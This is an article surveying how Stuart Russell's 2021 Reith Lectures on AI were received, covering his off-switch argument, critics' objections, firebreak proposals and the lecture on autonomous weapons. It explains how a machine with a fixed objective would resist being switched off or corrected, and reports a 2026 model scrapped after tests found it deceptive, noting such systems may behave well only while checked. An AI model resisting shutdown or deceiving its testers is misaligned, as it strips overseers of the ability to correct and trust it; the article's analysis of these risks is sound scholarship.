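# Reception and criticism of Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence"

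## What Russell argued on the BBC and how reviewers received it

Nearly every year since 1948, the BBC has invited a leading figure to give the Reith Lectures, a series of radio lectures on a subject of the day. It began the series to honour John Reith, its first director-general, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first set. *2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI* (McCarty, 2021), a notice to a scholarly mailing list, quotes the lectures' purpose as "to advance public understanding and debate".

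Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, titled "Living with Artificial Intelligence". Over four talks, he argued that engineers are wrong to build AI by giving machines fixed objectives, because people could lose control of these machines as they become more capable.

Russell was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded at Berkeley, noted in *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). Earlier lecturers on related subjects came from other fields. The industrialist Leon Bagrit spoke on automation in 1964, and the philosopher John Searle on minds and brains in 1984. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook in the field, and had taught many AI researchers the methods he was now warning were a mistake.

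Russell gave the talks before audiences in four cities in the autumn of 2021. The broadcaster Anita Anand chaired them, and a short round of questions followed each one. Radio 4, the BBC's main speech station, broadcast them on Wednesday mornings in December, and the World Service also carried them. AIhub (2021), an AI news website, listed the titles.

| | Title | Place of recording | Broadcast on Radio 4 |
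|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The biggest event in human history | Alan Turing Institute, British Library, London | 1 December 2021 |
| 2 | AI in warfare | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | 8 December 2021 |
| 3 | AI in the economy | Edinburgh | 15 December 2021 |
| 4 | AI: A future for humans | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | 22 December 2021 |

The dates of the second and third lectures are inferred from the weekly broadcast slot, and the third lecture's location, Edinburgh, is inferred because the other three lectures were given in the other cities. No audience figure for the series has been found.

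### The argument

Russell began by defining people as intelligent to the extent that they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied this idea to machines in the 1950s. Because a machine has no objectives of its own, somebody has to give it one, and the machine then works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay published in *Dædalus* a few months after the lectures, follows them closely and gives two examples of the model. A route-planner receives a goal and a measure of cost, and finds the lowest-cost sequence of steps to the goal. A reinforcement learning system receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error to behave in whichever way should earn the most reward over time.

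The arrangement works well for chess or Go, where the rules determine who wins. It goes wrong outside games because nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a machine ignores whatever its objective leaves out. This hardly matters with a weak machine, since someone notices the bad result and changes the instructions. But a very capable machine has a reason to act in advance to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting its objective, since either would stop it from achieving that objective. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose writer attended the first lecture, quotes Russell as telling the audience that if we put the wrong objective into such a machine, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose".

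Russell argued that a competent machine with a badly chosen objective can do harm without being conscious or malicious. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a listener's summary on the World Socialist Movement's website, reports that the first lecture treated machine consciousness as irrelevant. In the essay, Russell compares such a machine to the genie who grants three wishes, where the third wish is always to undo the first two.

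In the first lecture, Russell said that general-purpose AI could bring everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. By general-purpose AI he means AI that can quickly learn to do well at the full range of tasks humans can do. Raising the whole world to the level of the 88th percentile in the United States would multiply global output almost tenfold, and in the essay he valued the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion in present money. That is far more than anyone now spends on AI research, and he concluded that momentum towards general-purpose AI looked unstoppable. He therefore proposed changing how engineers design AI rather than asking them to stop.

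Russell used social media as a present-day example. In a *Guardian* interview before the broadcasts, reported in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Nicola Davis, 2021), he said that the algorithms that choose what people read and watch already have great control over what goes into their heads. The company sets the algorithm to maximise clicks. It can do this by finding things a person likes, or by gradually changing the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, and nothing in the objective favours the first method. The example is useful because these systems cannot plan or understand what they recommend, yet on Russell's account they still do harm because their objective is wrong.

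The example is less clean than it looks because the companies chose the objective and make money from it, so the result could equally be described as a business working as intended. Russell partly answered this in the first lecture. He said that people have called corporations profit-maximising algorithms, but that it is silly to blame them when "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

Russell told the London audience that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI". He also said it makes no sense to talk of a machine's IQ, because a search engine has a superb memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans superbly but cannot remember. In the essay he called it overly optimistic to think that more data and computing power would be enough. He thought conceptual breakthroughs were needed first in understanding language, making decisions over long periods and accumulating knowledge.

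He then told a story to caution against taking comfort from this. On 11 September 1933, someone asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people would unlock atomic energy in the next thirty years. Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for power there was talking moonshine. The next morning, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in the *Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said the problem had gone "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours".

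"Essentially solved" is an overstatement. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but no element that would sustain one, and the first working reactor came nine years later, though that was still well within Rutherford's thirty. The story shows that an expert's confidence that something is far away is poor evidence when the missing piece is an idea, because nobody can predict when someone will have it. Russell's own doubts about scale illustrate this, since the chatbots that surprised many people a year later depended heavily on bigger models and more text. The story cannot show that general-purpose AI is near, and Russell did not use it to argue that.

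The remedy is to drop the fixed objective. Russell proposed three principles for the design of AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain, at the start, what those preferences are.
3. The machine's ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second point matters most. "We have to build AI systems that know they don't know the true objective," Russell said, and the reason is easiest to see with an off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to its owner, U. The expected value of going ahead is the average of U, and the value of switching itself off is zero. The robot can also wait and let the owner decide. An owner who knows what he wants will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting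 is the average of U with negative values counted as zero. This is never less than the value of going ahead or switching off. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to leave the switch alone.

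This is a small version of what Russell calls an assistance game, in which a human knows the goal and a robot must pursue that goal while learning what it is. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes the owner knows what he wants. Russell listed the open problems himself in the essay: people often act against their own preferences (the loser of a chess game made losing moves but did not want to lose), their preferences conflict with other people's, and their preferences change over time, perhaps because a machine has been nudging them.

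### The press

Newspapers promoted the series by emphasizing the danger of AI. MailOnline's *Today's Radio* (2021) gave the first lecture four stars and led with Stephen Hawking's 2014 statement that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Hawking had published that statement in an article he signed jointly with Russell and two physicists. A second MailOnline listing, *The Reith Lectures Radio 4, 9am* (2021), was less dramatic and advertised the birth of AI, "its successes, failures and risks".

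The *Guardian* interview, published on 29 October, took its headline from Russell's reply when Davis asked whether AI researchers had become spooked by their own success: "Yeah, I think we are increasingly spooked." The article opens with Russell comparing the advance of AI to the development of the atom bomb and calling for international treaties, a passage that also appears in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*. He also said that most experts expected machines more intelligent than humans within the century. Readers of the interview would have expected the lectures to offer something more alarming than "a long way".

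The radio critic of The Herald, the Glasgow newspaper, followed the lecture's order and understood its point. The review opens with Russell "consolingly" telling his audience that the machines are not about to take over. It then retells the Rutherford story at length, including its moral that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when the future is at stake. The critic goes on to ask who will be doing the thinking about that future, recalls that the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had just talked to a business conference about Peppa Pig, and spends most of the rest of the review on a radio profile of the cartoon. This is a fair enough joke about whether governments are up to the job, but the review does not examine Russell's argument.

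Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), which also covered a series on sperm donors found online and a comedy show, engaged with the idea more closely. The reviewer inverted Russell's definition of intelligence, suggesting that humans are perhaps stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve their objectives. The reviewer's example was a couple from the sperm donor series who were so desperate to conceive that they were starting to consider extreme measures, and who in that state behaved like the machines in a horror film. The review then argued that the pursuit of clicks had made social media "structurally antagonistic", by design or by accident. The reviewer's qualification, "(arguably) unintended", points to a weakness in Russell's example, since the effect may have been intended. Russell used social media as a small, early case of a much larger future danger, but the review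 made it the main subject and drew from it a lesson about how people ought to treat one another.

The strongest version of Russell's argument was written for schools. *The most profound change in human history*, a news article from The Day for classroom use, called the first lecture "an explosive warning". It explains the definition of intelligence clearly and adds a vivid example of an AI built to make money on the stock market that buys shares in arms companies and then starts a world war. It departs from Russell on two points. It suggests that general-purpose AI "might not be too far off" because 40 organisations are researching it, although Russell had told his audience the opposite. It also gives pupils the idea of teaching AI to think morally as the remedy to debate, whereas Russell proposed a machine that starts out unsure what people want and keeps checking. The opposing side in the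 classroom debate accuses him of "doom-mongering". Some of the article's dramatic language came from the October announcement of the series, which the headline and the question beneath it repeat almost word for word.

All three reviewers wrote only about the first lecture, and none mentions the three principles, perhaps because they filed before Russell had presented his remedy. *Prospect* printed the principles in full in a long and partly sceptical essay on the day of the last broadcast. A columnist for APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, used the lectures as a starting point for his own ideas. The University of Surrey's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems* carried a same-day comment from one of the university's professors, who wanted stronger controls than Russell's three principles.

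Those are few published responses for the BBC's most prestigious lectures. No full review has turned up in the *Times*, the *Telegraph*, the *Financial Times*, the *New Statesman* or the *Spectator*. There also appears to be no discussion by AI safety researchers on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, the two websites where one would most expect praise. Radio columns are short and often paywalled, so some reviews were probably missed. The researchers may not have discussed the lectures because Russell had already made the same case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

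The little praise there is comes from sympathetic sources. James Manyika (2022) quoted the first lecture's claim about the biggest event in human history near the start of *Getting AI Right*, his introduction to an issue of *Dædalus* to which Russell contributed. The hosts of the podcast London Futurists later counted the lectures among Russell's accolades, and joked that the greatest was having Johnny Depp play someone very like him in a film.

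The best case for the lectures, reviews aside, is that a leading researcher used them to explain to people with no technical training why a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective is dangerous and what a better design might look like. Before the Newcastle recording was broadcast, UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from the national research funder, quoted Russell as saying that AI was everywhere in the media "yet the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few". He was right, and the BBC gave him four mornings on national radio, with free recordings and transcripts afterwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a day short of a year after the first broadcast. By then, listeners had heard the control problem explained in plain English and had been warned, correctly, not to count on a long wait for more capable AI.

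## Objections to the danger he described and to his remedy

The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin wrote the one full newspaper rebuttal, published in the *Guardian* in December 2021. They thought an existential threat from AI (human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future) was unlikely and far off. They were more worried about the big technology companies, which they wanted governments to regulate over disinformation, biased automated decisions and monopoly. No reply from Russell has been found.

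Most of the article is compatible with the lectures. A government can fine a company for biased software and also pay for research into controlling future machines. The article is an objection to Russell only if the threat he describes is remote enough to ignore, or if talking about it draws attention away from the companies.

### Companies and who controls AI

Russell shared much of the complaint about companies. In slides for a talk in September 2020, he put the algorithms that choose what people read under the heading "Social media catastrophe", and added, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, he said that it is silly to blame corporations, and then that we should change the rules they work under. In the third lecture he said that wealth rises to the top and does not trickle down, and that he knew of no near-term solution "other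 than redistribution". The summary's writer, who calls it "quick and sketchy", records nothing about monopoly or biased decisions, so Dubhashi and Lappin may have had a fair complaint on those points.

The World Socialist Movement's summary does not comment on the remark that corporations are not to blame. One would expect its writer to object, since the movement wants to replace private companies with common ownership. An easy retort is that large companies lobby over the rules and so help to write them.

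APC's columnist raised the question of power more forcefully. He thought that films about rogue machines distract people from the relationship now forming between humans and machines, including whether public services will use AI to improve their results or to cut costs. He also thought Russell too hopeful that governments and businesses would cooperate. The United States and China are competing, and most countries in the global South have no real say in how the technology is managed. This inequality also affects Russell's remedy, because a machine that learns what people want from their behaviour will learn most from the people whose behaviour it records, and most of them are not among the world's poor.

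The columnist argued that rules made today limit the rules governments can make later, which gives people a reason to regulate now whether they worry about present harms or the long-term danger. He did not ask Russell to drop the long-term danger.

Russell devoted a whole lecture to the near-term worry about jobs, and he expected general-purpose AI to reduce employment in virtually every sector. Prospect's writer thought it "historically illiterate" to imagine simple mass unemployment or total leisure, because the factory and the car changed societies in ways that had little to do with their original purpose. Iis Tussyadiah, a professor at the University of Surrey, was closer to Russell. In the university's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), she expected abundant leisure, with people still in demand for work that depends on emotional and social relations.

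No published response to the lectures has turned up from a researcher in AI ethics, the field most concerned with present harms. Kate Crawford, a well-known scholar in that field, was a guest on the first of four companion episodes that the BBC science programme *The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry* made about the lectures. In 2016, five years before the lectures, she and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research, and later researchers cite that article for the worry that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

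### How far off

In 2021 Russell and his critics held similar views on timing but disagreed over what to do about a distant danger. He had said that general-purpose AI was a long way away, and in the third lecture he said that most experts thought it plausible within the next few decades. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell had answered the claim that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity," he wrote. He also thought it odd for AI researchers to defend their field by saying that it would never succeed, and compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

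The time until the danger arrives has to be compared with the time the remedy takes. If a safe design needs thirty years of research, a danger forty years away leaves only ten years to spare.

The objection that general-purpose AI is "far off" is less convincing now than it was in 2021. In late 2026 a single commercial model can hold a conversation, write large programs and do research-level mathematics. Prospect's writer had pointed in 2021 to machines' lack of common sense, a problem serious enough for the American defence research agency DARPA to start a programme on it. Machines have since improved a great deal in this respect. People who build these systems now commonly forecast that general-purpose AI is a few years away, a view that sounded eccentric when Russell spoke.

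*The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the institute's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The institute exists to warn about this danger and is hardly neutral, but Russell's own estimate of a "few decades" now looks slow too.

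None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. Dubhashi and Lappin called it both "unlikely" and "far off", and faster progress is direct evidence against only the second claim. Whether a capable machine would escape control depends on its goals and on what people can do to prevent it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on distraction. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*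 so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits. In the first study, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in the second study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated the two separately. In the third, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average ratings, compared with the control group.

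| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

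The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the third study, respondents in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third study, but that study had no British participants, so nobody has rechecked the result on the public Russell was addressing.

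A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, whereas Dubhashi and Lappin were writing about regulation. Even if voters worry about both problems, a minister may have time to legislate on only one.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at the political side of the distraction argument. They broke it into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy while asking to regulate themselves, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems.

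Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They did accept that there are some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, may do nothing about existential risk. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a few American examples cannot settle what happens in Britain. But it is up to the critics to show that attention was diverted, and so far they have not.

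Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even someone who agrees with Russell about the danger may win more support for regulation by citing Dubhashi and Lappin's list of harms.

### Whether a clever machine would know better

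Prospect's essay brought in an objection from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who had made it in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), well before the lectures. Pinker holds that stories of a superintelligent machine wrecking the world depend on two premises:

1. People are gifted enough to design an all-knowing and all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.
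2. The AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

He thinks each is absurd. The first sounds less absurd if the handover of control is gradual. Companies can give a machine a little more access each month because each step is useful and the last one went well.

Companies do test their systems, and Pinker can fairly point to a recent case. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. But OpenAI had built a deceptive model without intending to. Testing is also less reassuring for a deceptive system than for a bridge, since the system may behave well only while someone is checking.

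The second premise confuses understanding what people want with acting on it. Suppose a machine picks whichever action has the highest expected score, on a measure its designers chose. It uses its knowledge of human wishes to predict what will happen, including how people will react. That knowledge affects the machine's aim only if the score itself depends on those wishes. A machine scored on the number of paperclips it makes could know that nobody wanted to become paperclips, and it would use that knowledge to predict who would try to stop it. Confidence tricksters likewise often understand their victims' hopes very well.

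An example in the Prospect essay makes the same point against Pinker. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist in Berlin, imagined a machine instructed to sell more IVF treatment. It might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them would need IVF later. This plan requires a good grasp of human behaviour and doesn't depend on any misunderstanding.

The essay's writer valued Pinker's point mainly because it raises the question of what intelligence is, and asked whether a superintelligence that cannot attune itself to the needs of others is really so smart. One can refuse to call such a machine intelligent, but it would be no less able to achieve its goals.

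Willard McCarty, the scholar who announced the lectures to his mailing list, objected to Russell's definition of intelligence as success in achieving objectives. McCarty (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, pointed out that this definition leaves out many kinds of intelligence that people treasure. He noted that the passage of Aristotle Russell quoted in support is about practical wisdom, and he asked whether anyone recognised the supposedly well-known definition from the 1950s, for which Russell gave no source. He wrote that people had used the machine's kind of intelligence to redefine their own, and that accepting this seemed to him the greatest danger of AI. This is a good criticism of how Russell talks about people, but it does not remove the control problem, which requires only a machine that is good at achieving objectives, whatever that ability is called.

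Pinker's objection is stronger against the systems that companies have built. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from people's ratings of their answers, so they usually interpret a request as the user meant it. A chatbot asked for the quickest way to the airport does not propose driving along the pavement, so the literal-minded genie in Russell's essay is a poor comparison. Training produces this habit of interpreting requests sensibly, but it can also produce deception, as OpenAI found. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton drew the same distinction in September 2026, in remarks quoted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said of AI systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal they have. This is one expert's opinion, but Pinker needs to answer it, and he does not do so by calling the machine stupid.

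The Prospect essay also doubted whether "general-purpose intelligence" means anything definite. Russell talked of a machine with all human skills and more. The writer replied that no known mind is a set of modules that one can add or leave out, and that a machine with all our abilities might need our capacity for feeling too. The writer drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we want tools, not artificial people, and asked why anyone would put bridge-building, cooking and teaching a child to read into one machine. Companies have since found a commercial reason to combine abilities, because one large model trained on almost everything turned out to be more useful than a separate tool for each task, and they could build it without first settling whether it feels anything.

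Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's simpler answer to the whole problem: if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, "don't build one." They agree that people can make important choices before such a machine exists. They put much less trust in later choices, such as pulling the plug, because a superintelligent machine could manipulate the people making them. Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at Surrey, came close to Pinker's view when he objected to the third lecture's "implied assumption that we will lose control to machines." He said people have the power to design AI that leaves decisions in the right place. Russell would agree that people have this power, since his fourth lecture was about how to use it.

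### Whether uncertainty is enough

Commenting on the fourth lecture for the University of Surrey, Hilton called for "more robust controls" than Russell's three principles and for "firebreaks", points at which a machine must check with real people before going on. He said parents facing school closures might welcome the robot in Russell's example that looks after children, but they should limit its responsibilities and oversee the values it teaches, as they would with a private tutor.

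The difference is easy to miss because Russell's machine also checks with people. An example with a household robot illustrates it. The robot is tidying a room and finds a bundle of old papers. Throwing out rubbish is worth 1 to the owner, throwing out papers that matter is worth -50, and leaving the bundle alone is worth 0. The robot estimates a 5 per cent chance that the papers matter.

Throwing the papers out has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55. If the owner answers correctly, asking first has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75, where 0.2 is the penalty for interrupting. The robot therefore asks because it is uncertain about what the owner wants, whereas a robot with the fixed objective of a clear floor would have thrown the papers out.

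Suppose the owner is tired and approves throwing away half of the important papers. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 − 0.2, or −0.5, which is worse than leaving the bundle alone. Hilton anticipated this problem. He said that because people are flawed, firebreaks should challenge them and not just let them take the easy option. For example, the robot might point out that the top letter is from the owner's mother.

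The robot can also become overconfident. If it watches the owner throw away paper for a year, it might cut its estimate to 0.1 per cent. Throwing the bundle out is then worth 0.949 and asking only 0.799, so it stops asking. If the owner was throwing away junk mail and this bundle is something else, the robot is confident but wrong, and its uncertainty no longer protects anyone. A firebreak that applies however confident the robot is would still catch the mistake, but it would also interrupt the owner needlessly whenever the robot was right, losing 0.2 each time.

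Hilton's proposal adds to Russell's but does not replace it, because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to get round a firebreak. The firebreak works best on a machine that already has a reason to accept correction.

The robot has an easier job than most machines would, because it has one owner. If the owner's sister wants the letters, somebody has to decide whose preferences count. *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, the Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry companion episode on the fourth lecture, asked its guests whose morals we should pick. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell called the variety of human values "far from impossible to handle" and gave the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. He added that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma." That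 is a fair reply about extinction, but it helps much less with ordinary disputes, where adding up utilities means comparing how much the letters matter to two people, and where a majority's preferences can outweigh a minority's strongest wishes.

*Prospect* compared Russell's three principles to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order. Most of the stories in *I, Robot* show the laws going wrong. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell himself recalled that the European Union had asked whether it could make Asimov's laws legally binding, and that he had called them illogical and unworkable. His principles also work differently, because Asimov's robots have fixed orders while Russell's machine has to find out what people want. But the comparison does identify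 a weakness, since both sets of rules depend heavily on one vague word. Asimov's robots have to interpret "harm", and Russell's machine has to interpret "preferences" from behaviour that is often careless or mistaken.

Russell's principles describe what a machine should aim at, but engineers do not write an aim into a language model as they would into a route planner. They train the model on examples and ratings, then test the result. Nobody has shown how to make a large model reliably uncertain about what people want in the way Russell's mathematics requires.

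Russell regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his October 2026 interview with The Information. People took the term to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, a goal he considers unattainable. In the lectures, he had likewise argued for machines that stay uncertain about what we want. The interview could give the impression that he had given up on this remedy, because he said "I think it's about time" of OpenAI's decision to scrap its model, and the headline was that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible.

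Russell seems to have become stricter about how to make companies build such machines. In the 2021 summary he expected businesses to follow the principles largely out of self-interest, to avoid bad press and payouts, with codes of conduct to restrain the rush to be first. In 2026 he wanted compulsory state certification before release, as for airliners, and criticised a proposal from the leaders of the AI company Anthropic to slow development instead. That brings him closer to Hilton, who demanded stronger controls, and to Dubhashi and Lappin, who demanded that governments regulate the companies. AI systems are harder to certify than airliners, because engineers know more about how aircraft fail and an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested.

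## Objections to the lecture on AI in warfare

In his second lecture, Russell called for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Keith Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a 2022 paper for a conference on cyber warfare, is about this lecture and is the only academic critique of the series. Scott found the talk interesting and well expressed, but objected that the BBC had let a campaigner present one side of an argument as if it were an expert's survey of the subject.

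### The case for a ban

Russell told his Manchester audience that people wrongly think of autonomous weapons as science fiction. "You can buy them today," he said, as quoted in a sympathetic essay on Common Dreams (2022), an American progressive news site. His example was the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter the size of a dinner plate that can carry a kilogram of explosive. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the network in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. As in the first lecture, Russell treated consciousness as irrelevant to the danger.

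Russell explained the idea more fully in "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons", a spring 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A programmer writes a chess program, but the program chooses the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon chooses targets in the same sense. Russell argued that engineers had all the necessary parts by 2015, and that the job was easier than building a self-driving car, because a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough. An attacker who wants to be surer can send three weapons, and if their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 per cent.

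Russell's main argument is that without pilots, one person could launch as many weapons as he can afford, whereas a large attack with piloted drones needs a large force. In the essay, he imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill someone with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container holding a million of them. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on 15 June 2023 that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

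It is hard to believe that an armed quadcopter could be priced like a landmine, which has no motors, camera or computer. But even at £100 each, a million would cost £100 million, roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft. Small quadcopters can fly only for minutes and people can hide indoors, yet if a million were launched and nine out of ten failed, the attack would still kill 100,000 people. The attacker could also select victims by age, sex or ethnicity. For these reasons, Russell describes such devices as weapons of mass destruction.

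According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell's greatest worry in the lecture was that cheap weapons would eventually reach everyone. He was optimistic about a treaty because governments had already agreed to limit chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, landmines and blinding lasers.

American and British diplomats have argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Russell answered in the 2022 essay that this argument assumes armies will use the weapons as they now use piloted drones. A weapon that halves the civilian deaths per strike still raises the total if armies carry out three times as many strikes.

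Common Dreams supported a ban on autonomous weapons but rejected a common argument for it, that such weapons remove human responsibility for killing. It argued that whoever deploys an unreliable weapon is still to blame for its mistakes. Russell similarly told the Lords committee that launching a weapon known to be unable to tell civilians from soldiers would be a deliberate choice to attack indiscriminately.

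### Airtime and impartiality

Russell had worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and had helped make and narrate *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones kill politicians and students. Scott accepted that Russell might be right and should have a wide platform, but objected that he had no direct experience working with the military, and that the Reith Lectures made him "the de facto expert voice" and pushed other positions into the background. Russell had, however, spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty.

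Scott timed Russell and the ten audience members who spoke in the broadcast. The last row below is the time left in the programme after subtracting the times he lists.

| Speaker | Time | Share of programme |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | 42 min 41 s | 73.7% |
| Three defence specialists | 4 min 43 s | 8.1% |
| Seven other audience members | 2 min 28 s | 4.3% |
| Everything else, mainly the chair, Anita Anand | about 8 min | 13.9% |

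The specialists, who were the people best placed to challenge Russell, were Air Commodore David Rowland of the Ministry of Defence, Steven Meers of the government's defence research laboratory, and Keith Dear of Fujitsu's defence business. They spoke for an average of 94 seconds each, compared with 21 for the other audience questioners, either by design or because they had more to say.

This count measures only how long people spoke, not what they said. Russell's total includes his answers to questions, and a lecturer can spend some of his time setting out his opponents' case. Scott does not report what the three specialists asked or how Russell replied, which would have been much better evidence. He also did not time any other Reith lecture, so readers cannot tell whether 74 per cent is unusual, though it sounds rather low for a lecture.

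Scott concedes that the programme was a lecture and not a debate, but he thinks the questions made it look like an open exchange when it was not. He also asks who chose the audience and what the editors cut, which are reasonable questions that timing the programme cannot answer.

The BBC's own standard is due impartiality, which, according to a line Scott quotes, does not require "absolute neutrality on every issue". The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom (2019), defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and type of programme, and says broadcasters need not give every view equal time. Scott himself cites a well-known failure of equal time, giving a climate-change sceptic as long as a climate scientist. His figures therefore cannot show that the BBC broke its standard.

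Ofcom's rules on "personal view" programmes are a better test. These programmes range from a campaigner's partisan case to an academic's considered opinion, and Russell was both campaigner and academic. The broadcaster must make clear at the outset that the programme is a personal view. On questions of public policy, it must also represent other views adequately, in the programme or across a linked series.

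In its episode description, *AI in warfare*, BBC Radio 4 told listeners that Russell would be "arguing for a system of global control", so nobody who read it would have expected a neutral survey. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, Russell also talked about *Slaughterbots* in the lecture, so he did not hide his part in the film. But Scott wanted the BBC to declare Russell's position at the start. The obvious place was Anand's introduction, which Scott does not quote.

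The second episode of the BBC's companion series, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, was about this lecture. The presenters asked Ulrike Franke, a specialist in the future of warfare at the European Council on Foreign Relations, whether anyone should build these weapons and whether a ban was possible. *Reith Lecture* (2021), a notice by the local peace group Salisbury CND, linked to the episode the day after the lecture. Scott does not mention the episode. He wanted a debate between Russell and a military opponent, and the listed guest was Franke, but Ofcom allows broadcasters to achieve balance across linked programmes. It is unclear from the episode's description how far Franke disagreed with Russell, and therefore how much balance the episode added.

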